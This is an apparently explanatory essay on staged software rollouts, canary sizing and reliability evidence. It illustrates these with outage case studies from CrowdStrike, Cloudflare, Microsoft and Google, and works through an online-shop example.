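Teams pick round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 20% for the stages of a rollout. They could instead calculate how large the next stage can be from the amount of harm they will accept. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a method for this, in which the team sets a budget for the total harm and a maximum probability of exceeding it, such as 5%.

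The harm is the difference between what happened to the users who got the new version and what would have happened to them with the old one. Nobody can observe this directly, because each user gets only one version at a time, so the method estimates it from the baseline. After each stage, it updates the estimate and its uncertainty, then chooses the largest next stage that keeps the risk within the limit, up to half of all users.

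A rough version of the calculation works for the shop. In its first stage, 14 of 1,000 checkouts failed with the new code and 10 of 1,000 with the old. Suppose the owners accept a 1% risk of causing more than 100 extra failures. The best estimate of the increase is 0.4 percentage points, but the data leave about a 1% chance that it is more than 1.5 points. With a 1.5-point increase, 100 extra failures would take about 6,500 checkouts. The shop has already used 1,000, so the next stage should have no more than about 5,500, instead of the 10,000 the shop used.

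The method also divides the permitted risk among the stages. With ten stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage can have a risk of about 0.5%. Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 rollouts for each of several kinds of data, and the budget ran out about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% limit. Holding back some of the budget at first sped up the rollout of a feature that began badly and then improved, because more was left when the feature was ready to expand.

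They also compared the method with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users based on the company's group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule was roughly the one the method would produce if part of a budget were reserved for later stages.

The method failed in a simulation where the new version got worse at every stage. The method predicts the harm at the next stage from the earlier ones, so the actual harm kept exceeding the forecast. Real software can behave this way, for example when a fault appears only under heavy load and the load grows with every expansion.

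### What a clean run can prove

For some systems, even one failure in a billion hours is too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to calculate how long it would take to test such software. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a team testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

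Popular consumer software is in a better position. If a billion people use an app for an hour a day, it accumulates 10 billion hours of use in ten days, but only if everyone has the new version. A 1% canary would need 1,000 days to accumulate as many hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a period without any failures. For someone who knows nothing else about the software, they derived a simple rule:

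*chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

Here *t₀* is the number of failure-free hours so far. When *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a billion hours without failure give only an even chance of another billion. If a team's only evidence were a canary that ran for three hours without a crash, the chance of getting through the following week without one would be 3/171, or less than 2%.

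A team normally has other evidence besides the canary. Earlier versions may have run well for years, or somebody may have read the change and found it harmless. But most of the confidence then comes from that other evidence, and the canary adds little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the system will meet that target before the test begins.

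Fixing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier operation, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no upper limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and the only way they found to become confident in a fix was another long run without failures. A team that releases several times a day never runs any version for that long.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of testing because computers had become far faster. The main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and could detect wrong answers. They also objected to readers attributing to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

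### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Finding and fixing faults gets harder as software improves, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command-and-control system was tested, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

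The best-known evidence on rare faults comes from a 1984 study of IBM software by Edward Adams. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A contributor to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, points out that the data set is tiny. But it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software, which is needed to calculate how often a fault causes an error. IBM had these records because it charged customers by machine usage.

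Adams also found that a small proportion of faults caused most failures in operation, according to the summary in Fenton and Neil's *Software metrics* (1999). A staged rollout that catches only the faults that often cause failures can therefore prevent most of the failures users would otherwise have had, even if it leaves most of the faults in place.

A canary will still miss most rare faults. Suppose a company runs its software on 10,000 machines and uses 100 of them as the canary. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of running time would appear in the canary about once every 50 years, and the company would have to wait 150 years for a 95% chance of seeing it. Across all 10,000 machines, the fault would appear about twice a year. If the software had 100 such faults, they would cause about 200 failures a year, but only about two from each fault.

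## What happened when faulty updates went to every machine at once?

A small canary misses most rare faults, but it should catch one that crashes almost every machine within minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update with such a fault without using a canary. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres lost their systems.

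In late 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, had two outages that happened in a similar way. Both companies released new program code in stages, but the changes that set off these three outages counted as data or configuration and reached every machine almost at once.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. New versions of the sensor contain new code. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out data files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing two months after the outage, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these content updates a day (*An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

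In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could look for attacks on named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in that version. The definition of the new pattern listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

CrowdStrike's automated tests did not expose the mismatch because all 12 of their fixed cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

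On 19 July, CrowdStrike added two patterns, one of which had a specific value in that field. A program called the Content Validator checked the new file before release. CrowdStrike had designed the validator for 21 values, the number specified in the definition, so the file passed.

The sensor stored its 20 values as a row of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To find the 21st, it read past the end of the row, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated whatever came next in memory as another address. That address was invalid, and trying to use it caused a crash.

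When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the same mistake crashes the whole computer. Meyers defended that design at the hearing, arguing that a security product in the kernel can see everything that happens on the machine, block attacks and notice when an intruder tries to disable it.

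A bounds check, which refuses to read past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then days of repairs

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

The withdrawal usually came too late for a computer that had already crashed. The faulty file was still on its disk, and the sensor starts early in the boot process to catch malware that also starts early. The computer could therefore crash again before it downloaded the corrected file.

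Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire. Where a company had encrypted its disks with Microsoft's BitLocker, staff also had to find and type in each device's recovery key, TechInformed reported. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number the week before the outage, a difference within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

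*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from the cloud-outage insurer Parametrix, gives the best-known loss estimate. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them and cost each an average of about $44 million. The average for airlines was $143 million.

Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies, public services and most of the world, so the worldwide total was probably higher. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* also notes this limit. Parametrix published its figure only five days after the outage, though, when many companies were still repairing machines. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported two other forecasts of insured losses, which between them ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

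### What a 1% canary would have spared

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the computers first and had again taken 78 minutes to withdraw it. About 85,000 computers would have crashed, and about 8.4 million would have been spared. That estimate rests on four assumptions:

- **The canary resembled the other computers.** It had to include Windows machines with the February version of the sensor or a later one. Macs and Linux machines did not crash.
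- **The crash came quickly.** The sensor failed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe, and on a working computer that does not take long.
- **The team treated silence as a failure.** A crashed computer cannot send an error report, so a check that only counted reported errors might have passed the canary.
- **Nobody expanded the rollout early.** The second stage had to wait until the first had produced a result.

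The size of the outage supports the first two. The other two depend on how CrowdStrike would have designed the rollout.

The financial saving is harder to estimate because losses don't grow in proportion to the number of crashed machines. One per cent of $5.4 billion is $54 million, but an airline that loses one computer in a hundred can probably keep flying. If CrowdStrike had chosen whole customers for the canary instead of individual machines, one or two of the 125 companies would have suffered the full outage.

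CrowdStrike could also have found this fault without risking any customer's machine. It could have sent the file to a few of its own computers, where it already tried new sensor code first, or loaded it into a running sensor on one test machine. But it tested only the first pattern of each type in a running sensor, and relied on the validator for later ones.

The company now tests every new pattern and releases content in stages, first to its own computers, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, then to everyone else, with a waiting period between stages. Customers can also delay a content update or keep a particular version. Before the outage, they could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor's code but had no control over content, so even customers who did so received the faulty file in the same release as everyone else.

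CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a further protection for machines harmed by a faulty update during the canary stage. The sensor now detects when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switches it to safe mode. CrowdStrike still wants kernel access, but it is exploring with Microsoft how much work it could move out of the kernel.

### The code had already passed a staged rollout

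The July file triggered the failure, but the mismatch had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike had released that sensor version in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers. It then released four patterns of the new type without trouble.

| Date in 2024 | Release | 21st field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sensor version 7.11, available to all customers | Not yet in use | No crash |
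| 5 March | First pattern | Wildcard | No crash |
| 8–24 April | Three more patterns | Wildcard | No crash |
| 19 July | Two more patterns | Specific value in one of them | Crash |

A larger canary or a longer bake time in February would have made no difference. No data file used the 21st field yet, so this failure could not have happened on any machine.

CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists the earlier successful releases among the reasons the company trusted the July update. Those releases were weak evidence because all four had the same wildcard in the same place. Even a hundred more patterns with that wildcard would have worked without revealing the missing value.

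A canary could have caught the fault only when the data changed, five months after the code did. The data therefore needed its own staged rollout, since any new file could be the first to use some part of the program. CrowdStrike's repairs deal with both the code and the data. The company corrected the number of values, added a check that compares the number supplied with the number expected whenever it builds the sensor, and now tests every field with something other than a wildcard.

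### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers receive requests for its customers' websites, filter out attacks and pass on the rest. One filter uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The filter reads a file listing the traits, or "features", that the model uses. A database query generated a new copy of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network.

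Prince (2025) explains the cause of the faulty file in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Engineers were changing the database's permissions that morning to make its queries safer. The query that produced the file did not specify which database to list columns from, so under the new permissions it also found a second set and returned duplicates. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, and the servers' software could accept at most 200. The newer version of that software stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

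The engineers were updating the database one part at a time. This did nothing to limit how far the failure spread, because any updated part could generate a bad file for the entire network. It also made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted by another company, went down at the same time by coincidence.

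An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' first errors, but the team was not confident that the file was the cause until about 13:37. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers had sent out an older copy of the file. If the new file had gone to a few servers first, the team would have seen that only those servers were failing.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

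Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall had to inspect larger requests, so they raised the amount of data it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually.

During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. No customer depended on the tool, so they turned it off through the company's global configuration system, which sent changes to every server within seconds instead of in stages (Cloudflare, 2025).

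Turning off the tool exposed a mistake that had been in the older version of Cloudflare's software for years. The tool worked through a firewall rule that ran a second set of rules. Engineers had often used a kill switch to disable misbehaving rules, but never on a rule of this type. The software skipped the rule correctly, but then tried to process results that the rule had not produced, so the request it was handling failed.

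The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The change began to spread at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led the team to declare an incident at 08:50, and service was back at 09:12. Good telemetry helped keep the outage to 25 minutes, but it couldn't limit how many customers were affected, because the change had finished spreading before the alerts arrived.

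*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the reliability engineering blog Surfing Complexity, defends kill switches but points out that every safety feature adds complexity and new ways to fail. A kill switch is itself code, and a team that has never used it in a particular situation doesn't know whether it will work there. The online shop could reduce this risk by turning its discount flag off and on again while only 1% of customers have the new calculation.

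According to the same post, two outages in quick succession are not enough to conclude that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable, because random events also form clusters. If 12 independent accidents fell at random across 12 equal months, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about one in 18,600. Both faulty changes went through a system that could update the whole network in seconds, which is better evidence of a common weakness than the timing of the outages.

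### Why data and configuration escape the checks on code

A program's behaviour depends on both its code and the data it reads. Suppose the online shop keeps the sale percentage in a settings file. If somebody leaves the percentage blank, the code that calculates discounts might crash on every basket, even though that code hasn't changed since it passed its rollout.

Cloudflare already had strict controls for code. New software went first to its own employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, and the system could automatically reverse a release. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing similar outages, Cloudflare acknowledges that configuration changes had no such protection. A new setting reached 90% of the servers within seconds. Cloudflare had built the configuration system to apply customers' changes quickly, and its engineers used it for their changes too.

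CrowdStrike chose its release process for an update based on whether it considered the update code or data. Meyers testified that the company had not treated content updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information". He was right about what the files contained, but any file that can crash a computer needs a safe release process, however the company classifies it.

CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of its sensor to Microsoft's certification programme, where the sensor runs with the latest data files at the time, so the tests can't cover files that CrowdStrike writes months later.

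Frequent updates make staged rollout harder. Cloudflare's bot file changed every five minutes, so by the end of a three-hour canary there would have been 36 newer versions. Software generated the files, so there was no author to request a review and no obvious time for one. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check files from its own systems as carefully as it checks input from users.

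The gap is still avoidable. KL and colleagues reported that Meta sends configuration through the same kind of gate as code. Meyers told the hearing that he did not believe treating content as code was an industry standard. But Representative Eric Swalwell pointed to a similar failure at the security company Symantec in 2007, 17 years before CrowdStrike's. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally and removed code from the kernel.

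### What Cloudflare changed in 2026

Cloudflare completed its main repairs in spring 2026, along with new coding rules that AI reviewers enforce. Snapstone, the system at the centre of this work, brings staged rollouts to configuration changes. Cloudflare says it bundles a change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls the change back if something goes wrong. A package can contain a generated file like the one in November or a single switch like the one in December.

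Before Snapstone, Cloudflare teams could stage configuration changes, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many did not. Snapstone makes staging easier, but somebody still has to recognise that a piece of configuration is dangerous and add it to the system. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases".

With the second repair, a server that receives a bad file now keeps using the last configuration that worked, where possible. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". In November, it would have left the servers with a bot file a few minutes old, and customers would hardly have noticed.

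If no earlier version is available, the server either "fails open", letting traffic through unchecked, or "fails closed", blocking it. The team chooses which in advance. Failing open keeps websites running but may let attackers in, so the right choice depends on the product.

Falling back works only if the software can detect that the configuration is bad. A file with too many features is easy to reject. But if somebody at the online shop typed 2% instead of 20%, the software could still read the file, and the shop would charge the wrong price.

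Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One of these services is Workers, which runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers. Updates reach the copy for free customers first, so a fault should affect only that group while the team checks the update. Cloudflare can still release often, and in one week it started more than 50 deployments of the Workers system, some of them overlapping.

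Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected the failure. That is plausible for a file that causes immediate errors, but it is a prediction about a failure the engineers had already studied in detail.

Cloudflare's repair work also caused an outage. On 20 February 2026 the company deployed an automatic task to replace a risky manual process for removing customers' internet address ranges at their request. The task requested the list of ranges awaiting deletion but left out a value, so the server returned every customer range and the task began deleting them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability had once again contributed to an incident.

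The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in about three and a quarter hours. The task did less damage because it worked through the ranges gradually, but no automatic health check stopped it. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when deletions happen too quickly or affect too many customers.

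### Can security updates afford to wait?

Security companies have a reason to release updates quickly. Attackers change their methods, and a customer without the latest update may be exposed to an attack the company already knows how to stop. Prince considers frequent, rapid updates to the bot file critical for this reason. Meyers made a similar point to Congress about customers who choose to receive CrowdStrike's content later. Staging delays every update to guard against outages like CrowdStrike's, which are very rare.

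Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without a similar incident. At 11 content updates a day, it would release about 40,000 in that time, so a loss of $5.4 billion comes to $135,000 per update. If a canary would have prevented nearly all of that loss, then by this rough estimate staging is worthwhile as long as the delay costs customers a combined average of less than about $135,000 per update.

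The calculation assumes that the daily number stayed the same for ten years, counts losses only at the largest US companies and estimates how often such outages happen from a single one. It still suggests that the answer depends on the update. Stopping a ransomware attack in progress could easily be worth more than $135,000 to one customer, but many other updates can wait.

The July 2024 update could probably have waited. It was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, so a short delay would have postponed some data collection. In December, Cloudflare's engineers staged the urgent change that protected customers from the React vulnerability, but the change they sent everywhere in seconds only turned off a testing tool. Cloudflare acknowledges in its plan that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

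Even an urgent update can have a short first stage. Ten minutes on 1% of machines would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike crash, and everybody else would have received the update ten minutes later. Such a short stage would miss slower or rarer faults. The bot file, which is replaced every five minutes, could go to a few servers for the first minute, which would be long enough to see whether they crashed.

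CrowdStrike now gives customers some control over when they receive updates. Meyers suggested updating test machines early and critical systems later, and said CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice even when a threat is urgent. A hospital that waits a day gives other customers time to discover a faulty update, but it spends that day without the newest protection.

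## Which errors stay hidden until after the rollout has finished?

Delaying an update helps only if the fault appears during the delay. A mismatch had been in CrowdStrike's sensor for five months before a data file triggered it. In November 2026, a fault that had been in the code for nearly as long cut off most Microsoft 365 email for almost a day, although the staged rollout of that code had finished without trouble.

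### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers of Microsoft 365 to fix an earlier problem. Connections to Exchange Online, the company's email service, and to many of its other services pass through these servers. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the staged rollout took several weeks and nobody observed any issues. The new code then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm.

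At 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, engineers learned from an alert that Exchange Online had a problem. Most users could not reach their mailboxes, and other services failed where they depended on email or the same gateway. The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, counts it among the biggest outages in Microsoft 365's history.

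The final report, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), came out on 20 November. It blames a latent defect in Windows that existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online. Three conditions together triggered the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the Exchange gateways.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

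The preliminary report of 15 November attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers, to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If that is correct, Microsoft had some control over when one of the three conditions occurred.

The final report also changed the account of the damage. Office Watch, relying on the preliminary report, had written in *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that no email was lost. Microsoft later acknowledged that some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days had expired undelivered, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). The senders received delivery failure notices.

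### How a lock can stall a server

The preliminary report traced the stalled servers to lock contention. A server handles many requests at once by spreading them over its processor's cores. Some of the work uses shared data, such as a table of open connections, and two cores changing the table at the same moment could corrupt it. A core must therefore take a lock before using the table, and any other core that needs the table waits until the first core releases the lock. Contention means that many cores are waiting for the same lock.

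Suppose each request needs one millisecond of a core's time and holds the lock for a fiftieth of that. The lock then allows at most 50,000 requests a second, however many cores the server has. A server with 16 cores can process only 16,000 requests a second, so the lock doesn't limit it. A server with 64 cores could process 64,000, but the lock limits it to 50,000.

The delay also grows sharply as the lock nears full use. In the simplest model of a queue, if the lock is in use half the time, a request waits on average as long as one request holds the lock. The average wait is four times that holding time at 80% use, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. The waiting requests take up memory, and the cores may use processor time checking whether the lock is free. A server can therefore look healthy in the morning and stall in the afternoon with only modestly more traffic.

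This explains how a load test could miss the defect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker hardware with fewer cores, while the contention is worse on newer machines with more cores. Office Watch adds that the test traffic differed from the real traffic. In the example above, a team could run the 16-core server at full load for a month without getting near the lock's limit.

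### Three ordinary conditions at once

Microsoft considers the three conditions normal, even in combination, and says they would have caused no disruption without the defect. An invented example shows how a system can tolerate any two of them but fail under all three. Suppose a gateway server stalls at a certain load, and the ordinary daily peak reaches 75% of that load. Teams adds 20% to the traffic, and maintenance removes 14% of the servers.

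| Situation | Load on each server, as a share of the load that stalls it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary peak | 75% |
| Peak with fewer servers | 87% |
| Peak with Teams traffic | 90% |
| Quiet hours with fewer servers and Teams traffic | 70% |
| Peak with fewer servers and Teams traffic | 105% |

A rollout can easily miss such a combination. If maintenance reduced capacity on one day in 10 and Teams moved to this gateway on one day in 20, independently, both would happen on one day in 200. A three-week rollout would have about a 10% chance of including such a day, and even 100 days of normal operation would have only about a 39% chance.

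A bigger canary would not have improved those odds, because each gateway server carries roughly its usual share of the traffic whether 5% or 100% of the servers run the new code. If the three conditions had coincided while only 5% of the servers ran it, those servers would probably have stalled and the others could have taken over their traffic. The team would then have seen a clear difference between the canary and the baseline, with little harm to users.

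### From a few servers to four in five

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to servers that were still working. This is normally the right response, but those servers had the same defect, and the extra traffic pushed them towards the same limit, so each failure made the next more likely. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If the same traffic had kept arriving, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal load.

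Microsoft divides its infrastructure into regional "capacity units" to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. Information Age reports that this separation failed to stop the cascade because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Exchange Online also could not switch to Microsoft's other gateway system, and Office Watch attributes this to the scale of Exchange Online's traffic.

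The telemetry contained an early warning. Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways about 15 hours before the outage, and in those hours isolated servers in some regions began to fail. During the July rollout, a few failures among servers with the new code might have stopped the expansion. By November, every server had that code, so there were no servers without it left for comparison.

A team can keep a baseline for longer by leaving a small group of servers on the old version after the rollout. If those servers keep working while the updated ones stall, the new version is probably the cause. However, the old servers go without whatever the new version fixes, and the team has to maintain two versions, so this is usually a bad choice for a security fix.

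### Why no recent change was there to reverse

When a system fails, engineers usually look first at the most recent changes. On 12 November those were the maintenance and the Teams traffic, both routine, but the defect had been there since July. Information Age reports that three hours into the outage, engineers determined that the overload came from missing servers, not from an increase in total traffic. Restarting servers helped only briefly, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

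The July change was hard to reverse even after the engineers knew the cause of the outage. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the company's normal rollback and feature flags could not quickly revert code from several months earlier, according to Constantin. The engineers instead wrote an update that restored the old behaviour of the affected Windows code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches. Outlook on the web was working normally worldwide by 14:17.

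### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Microsoft's faulty code probably ran all the time, since the trouble came from how heavily the servers used it. By contrast, Google acknowledged in its incident report on Google Cloud's June 2025 outage that the failing path "was never exercised during this rollout". On 29 May, Google had added a new kind of quota check to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service has permission and is within its quota. Google released the check region by region, but only a new kind of policy could trigger the faulty code.

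Two weeks later, somebody added such a policy with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use the missing values and didn't handle the resulting error, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had built a switch, called a "red button", that turned off the new check, and within 40 minutes they had applied it everywhere. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in the largest region, because all the restarting copies of Service Control requested data from the same database at once.

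The new check had an off switch but no feature flag for introducing it gradually. According to Google's report, the company would have caught the problem in staging, its test environment, if it had used a flag. That would have required someone to add a policy of the new kind while the flag was on for only a few projects. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before adding the policy, the result would have been much the same as in June.

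### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is the network through which users reach many services in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Its outage on 29 October 2025 lasted more than eight hours and also disrupted Microsoft 365. The first explanation suggested that a software defect had let a faulty configuration skip the safety checks. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, a status page from an IT provider, passed on Microsoft's statement that the defect had allowed the deployment to "bypass safety validations". CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* also attributed the configuration's spread to a software defect.

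According to Microsoft's later review of the outage, the configuration did go through the staged rollout, and the health checks passed because nothing had gone wrong yet. A series of valid customer changes, handled by two versions of the management software, had produced data that the network's servers could not process. The servers accepted the data at first, but trying to process them in the background led to a crash about five minutes later. The rollout waited only about a minute between stages.

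| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A customer's change produces the faulty data |
| 15:36 | The data reach the first stage, a test environment |
| 15:39 | The data have reached most of the network |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash, in the test environment |
| 15:43 | The protection system stops further changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have spread throughout the network |

The first stage therefore revealed the fault, but it did so two minutes after most of the network had received the data. If the system had waited ten minutes before leaving the test environment, customers would probably have noticed nothing. A health check that waited for the servers to finish processing the data would also have caught the fault in time, without adding a fixed delay to every change.

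Because the rollout seemed to have succeeded, the system also saved the faulty data in its "last known good" configuration, the copy it keeps for rollbacks. CRN reports that engineers began deploying a good configuration at 17:40. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a service alert for Microsoft 365 customers, lists the disruption as ending at 00:05 the next day.

### What triggers a hidden error, and what could expose it

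Hidden errors can be sorted by what triggers them. The four main ways for a team to find one earlier are to extend the bake time, run a load test, read the code, or use fault injection, which means deliberately creating a problem, such as a lost server or a damaged file, to see how the system copes.

| Trigger | Longer bake time | Load test | Fault injection | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
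| Load | Only if the peak comes in time | Yes, with realistic hardware and traffic | Yes, by removing servers at a busy time | Sometimes |
| Date | Only if the date comes in time | No | Yes, by changing the clock | Often |
| Rare input | If enough users are in the canary | Only if the test traffic includes it | Yes, with unusual or damaged input | Often |
| Later configuration | No, if the setting comes after the rollout | No, unless the test uses the setting | Yes, with new or incomplete settings | Often |
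| Interaction with other changes | Only if both changes are present | Sometimes | Sometimes, by mixing versions | Rarely, from one change alone |

Some outages belong in more than one row. The Microsoft 365 outage was mainly a load problem, but it also depended on Teams traffic arriving from another system.

A load test can reveal errors that appear only under heavy load, provided the machines and traffic resemble production. Microsoft ran load tests and still missed the problem, so a record showing only that a load test passed is weak evidence. The team should also know how many cores the test machines had and how far the test went beyond the normal peak. If Microsoft had removed a seventh of the servers during a test at peak load, it might have found the problem while engineers were ready for it. Someone reading the code could have noticed a new lock, but to recognize the problem they would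 have needed to know how often each request used the lock and what hardware the code would run on.

Some errors appear only on certain dates. On 29 February 2012, a program in Azure tried to create security certificates that would last one year. It calculated the end date by adding one to the year and got 29 February 2013, which does not exist. According to Microsoft's summary of the resulting outage, the failures spread as the system moved work from apparently broken machines to healthy ones. Azure had gone on sale two years earlier and had never been through a leap day, so even a two-year bake time would have ended too soon. A test with the clock set to 29 February would have exposed the mistake in minutes, and someone who read "year plus one" in the code might well have thought of leap years. Similarly, the online shop could find its overlapping-sales error in June by setting a test system's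 date to late November.

A longer bake time gives a rare input more chances to occur, but a test can also supply it directly. Fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of odd or damaged inputs, is good at finding crashes but less useful for finding a wrong price, because the test needs the correct price for comparison. Someone reading the code may also think of the input, as with the €10 voucher on an €8 basket.

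An error can stay hidden until someone changes the configuration after the rollout. Google's quota check could have run for a year without failing if nobody had added a policy of the new kind. A team therefore has to test the settings the code permits as well as those in use, and roll out each later setting in stages. Reviewers commonly look for the kind of error handling that Google's code lacked. But Google normally requires a colleague to review each change, so a person probably looked at this code and missed the problem.

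**Interaction with other changes.** Two changes can each pass a rollout and fail only together. At the shop, one agent might add combined discounts while another changes how refunds work. Both rollouts could succeed if few customers return discounted goods in the first week. A reader who sees only one of the changes is unlikely to notice the conflict, and a canary that runs before the second change arrives is unlikely to expose it. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, but a team can test the combinations that are certain to occur. For example, if it updates its management software gradually, the old and new versions will run side by side for a while, as they did at Azure Front Door.

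A reader can consider conditions that a canary has not yet encountered. Readers do this unevenly, as the Google case suggests, and they are better at spotting a missing check than at predicting contention on a 64-core server. A malicious author could also write code that misbehaves only under some later condition, so a clean rollout does not prove good intent.

### Hidden faults in the safeguards

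Safeguards against a bad release can also contain latent defects, and a successful rollout barely exercises them. One example is the failed separation between Microsoft's regions in November 2026. Another is from September 2020, when Microsoft was changing the sign-in system for its services. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes the company's preliminary review. Changes normally went out to five groups over several days, starting with a test group with no customer data, then Microsoft's own staff, then customers. A latent defect made the deployment system misinterpret its instructions and send the change to all five groups at once.

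No one, including its author, could have found that defect by examining the sign-in change alone. Fault injection can help expose such defects. A team can give the deployment system damaged instructions and see whether it refuses to continue, or overload one region in a test environment and see whether the others keep working. Running such a test on the live system has risks, but the team can choose a quiet hour and have engineers ready to stop it.

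## Which errors happen in plain operation but never show in the telemetry?

Fault injection and longer bake times help catch errors that nothing has triggered yet, but they do little to catch an error that has been happening since the canary started without changing anything the team measures.

The telemetry doesn't show that the online shop charges €72 for a basket that should cost €70. The new code returns the price in 40 milliseconds with a success status code, and the payment goes through, so the error rate, response time and number of completed orders all look normal.

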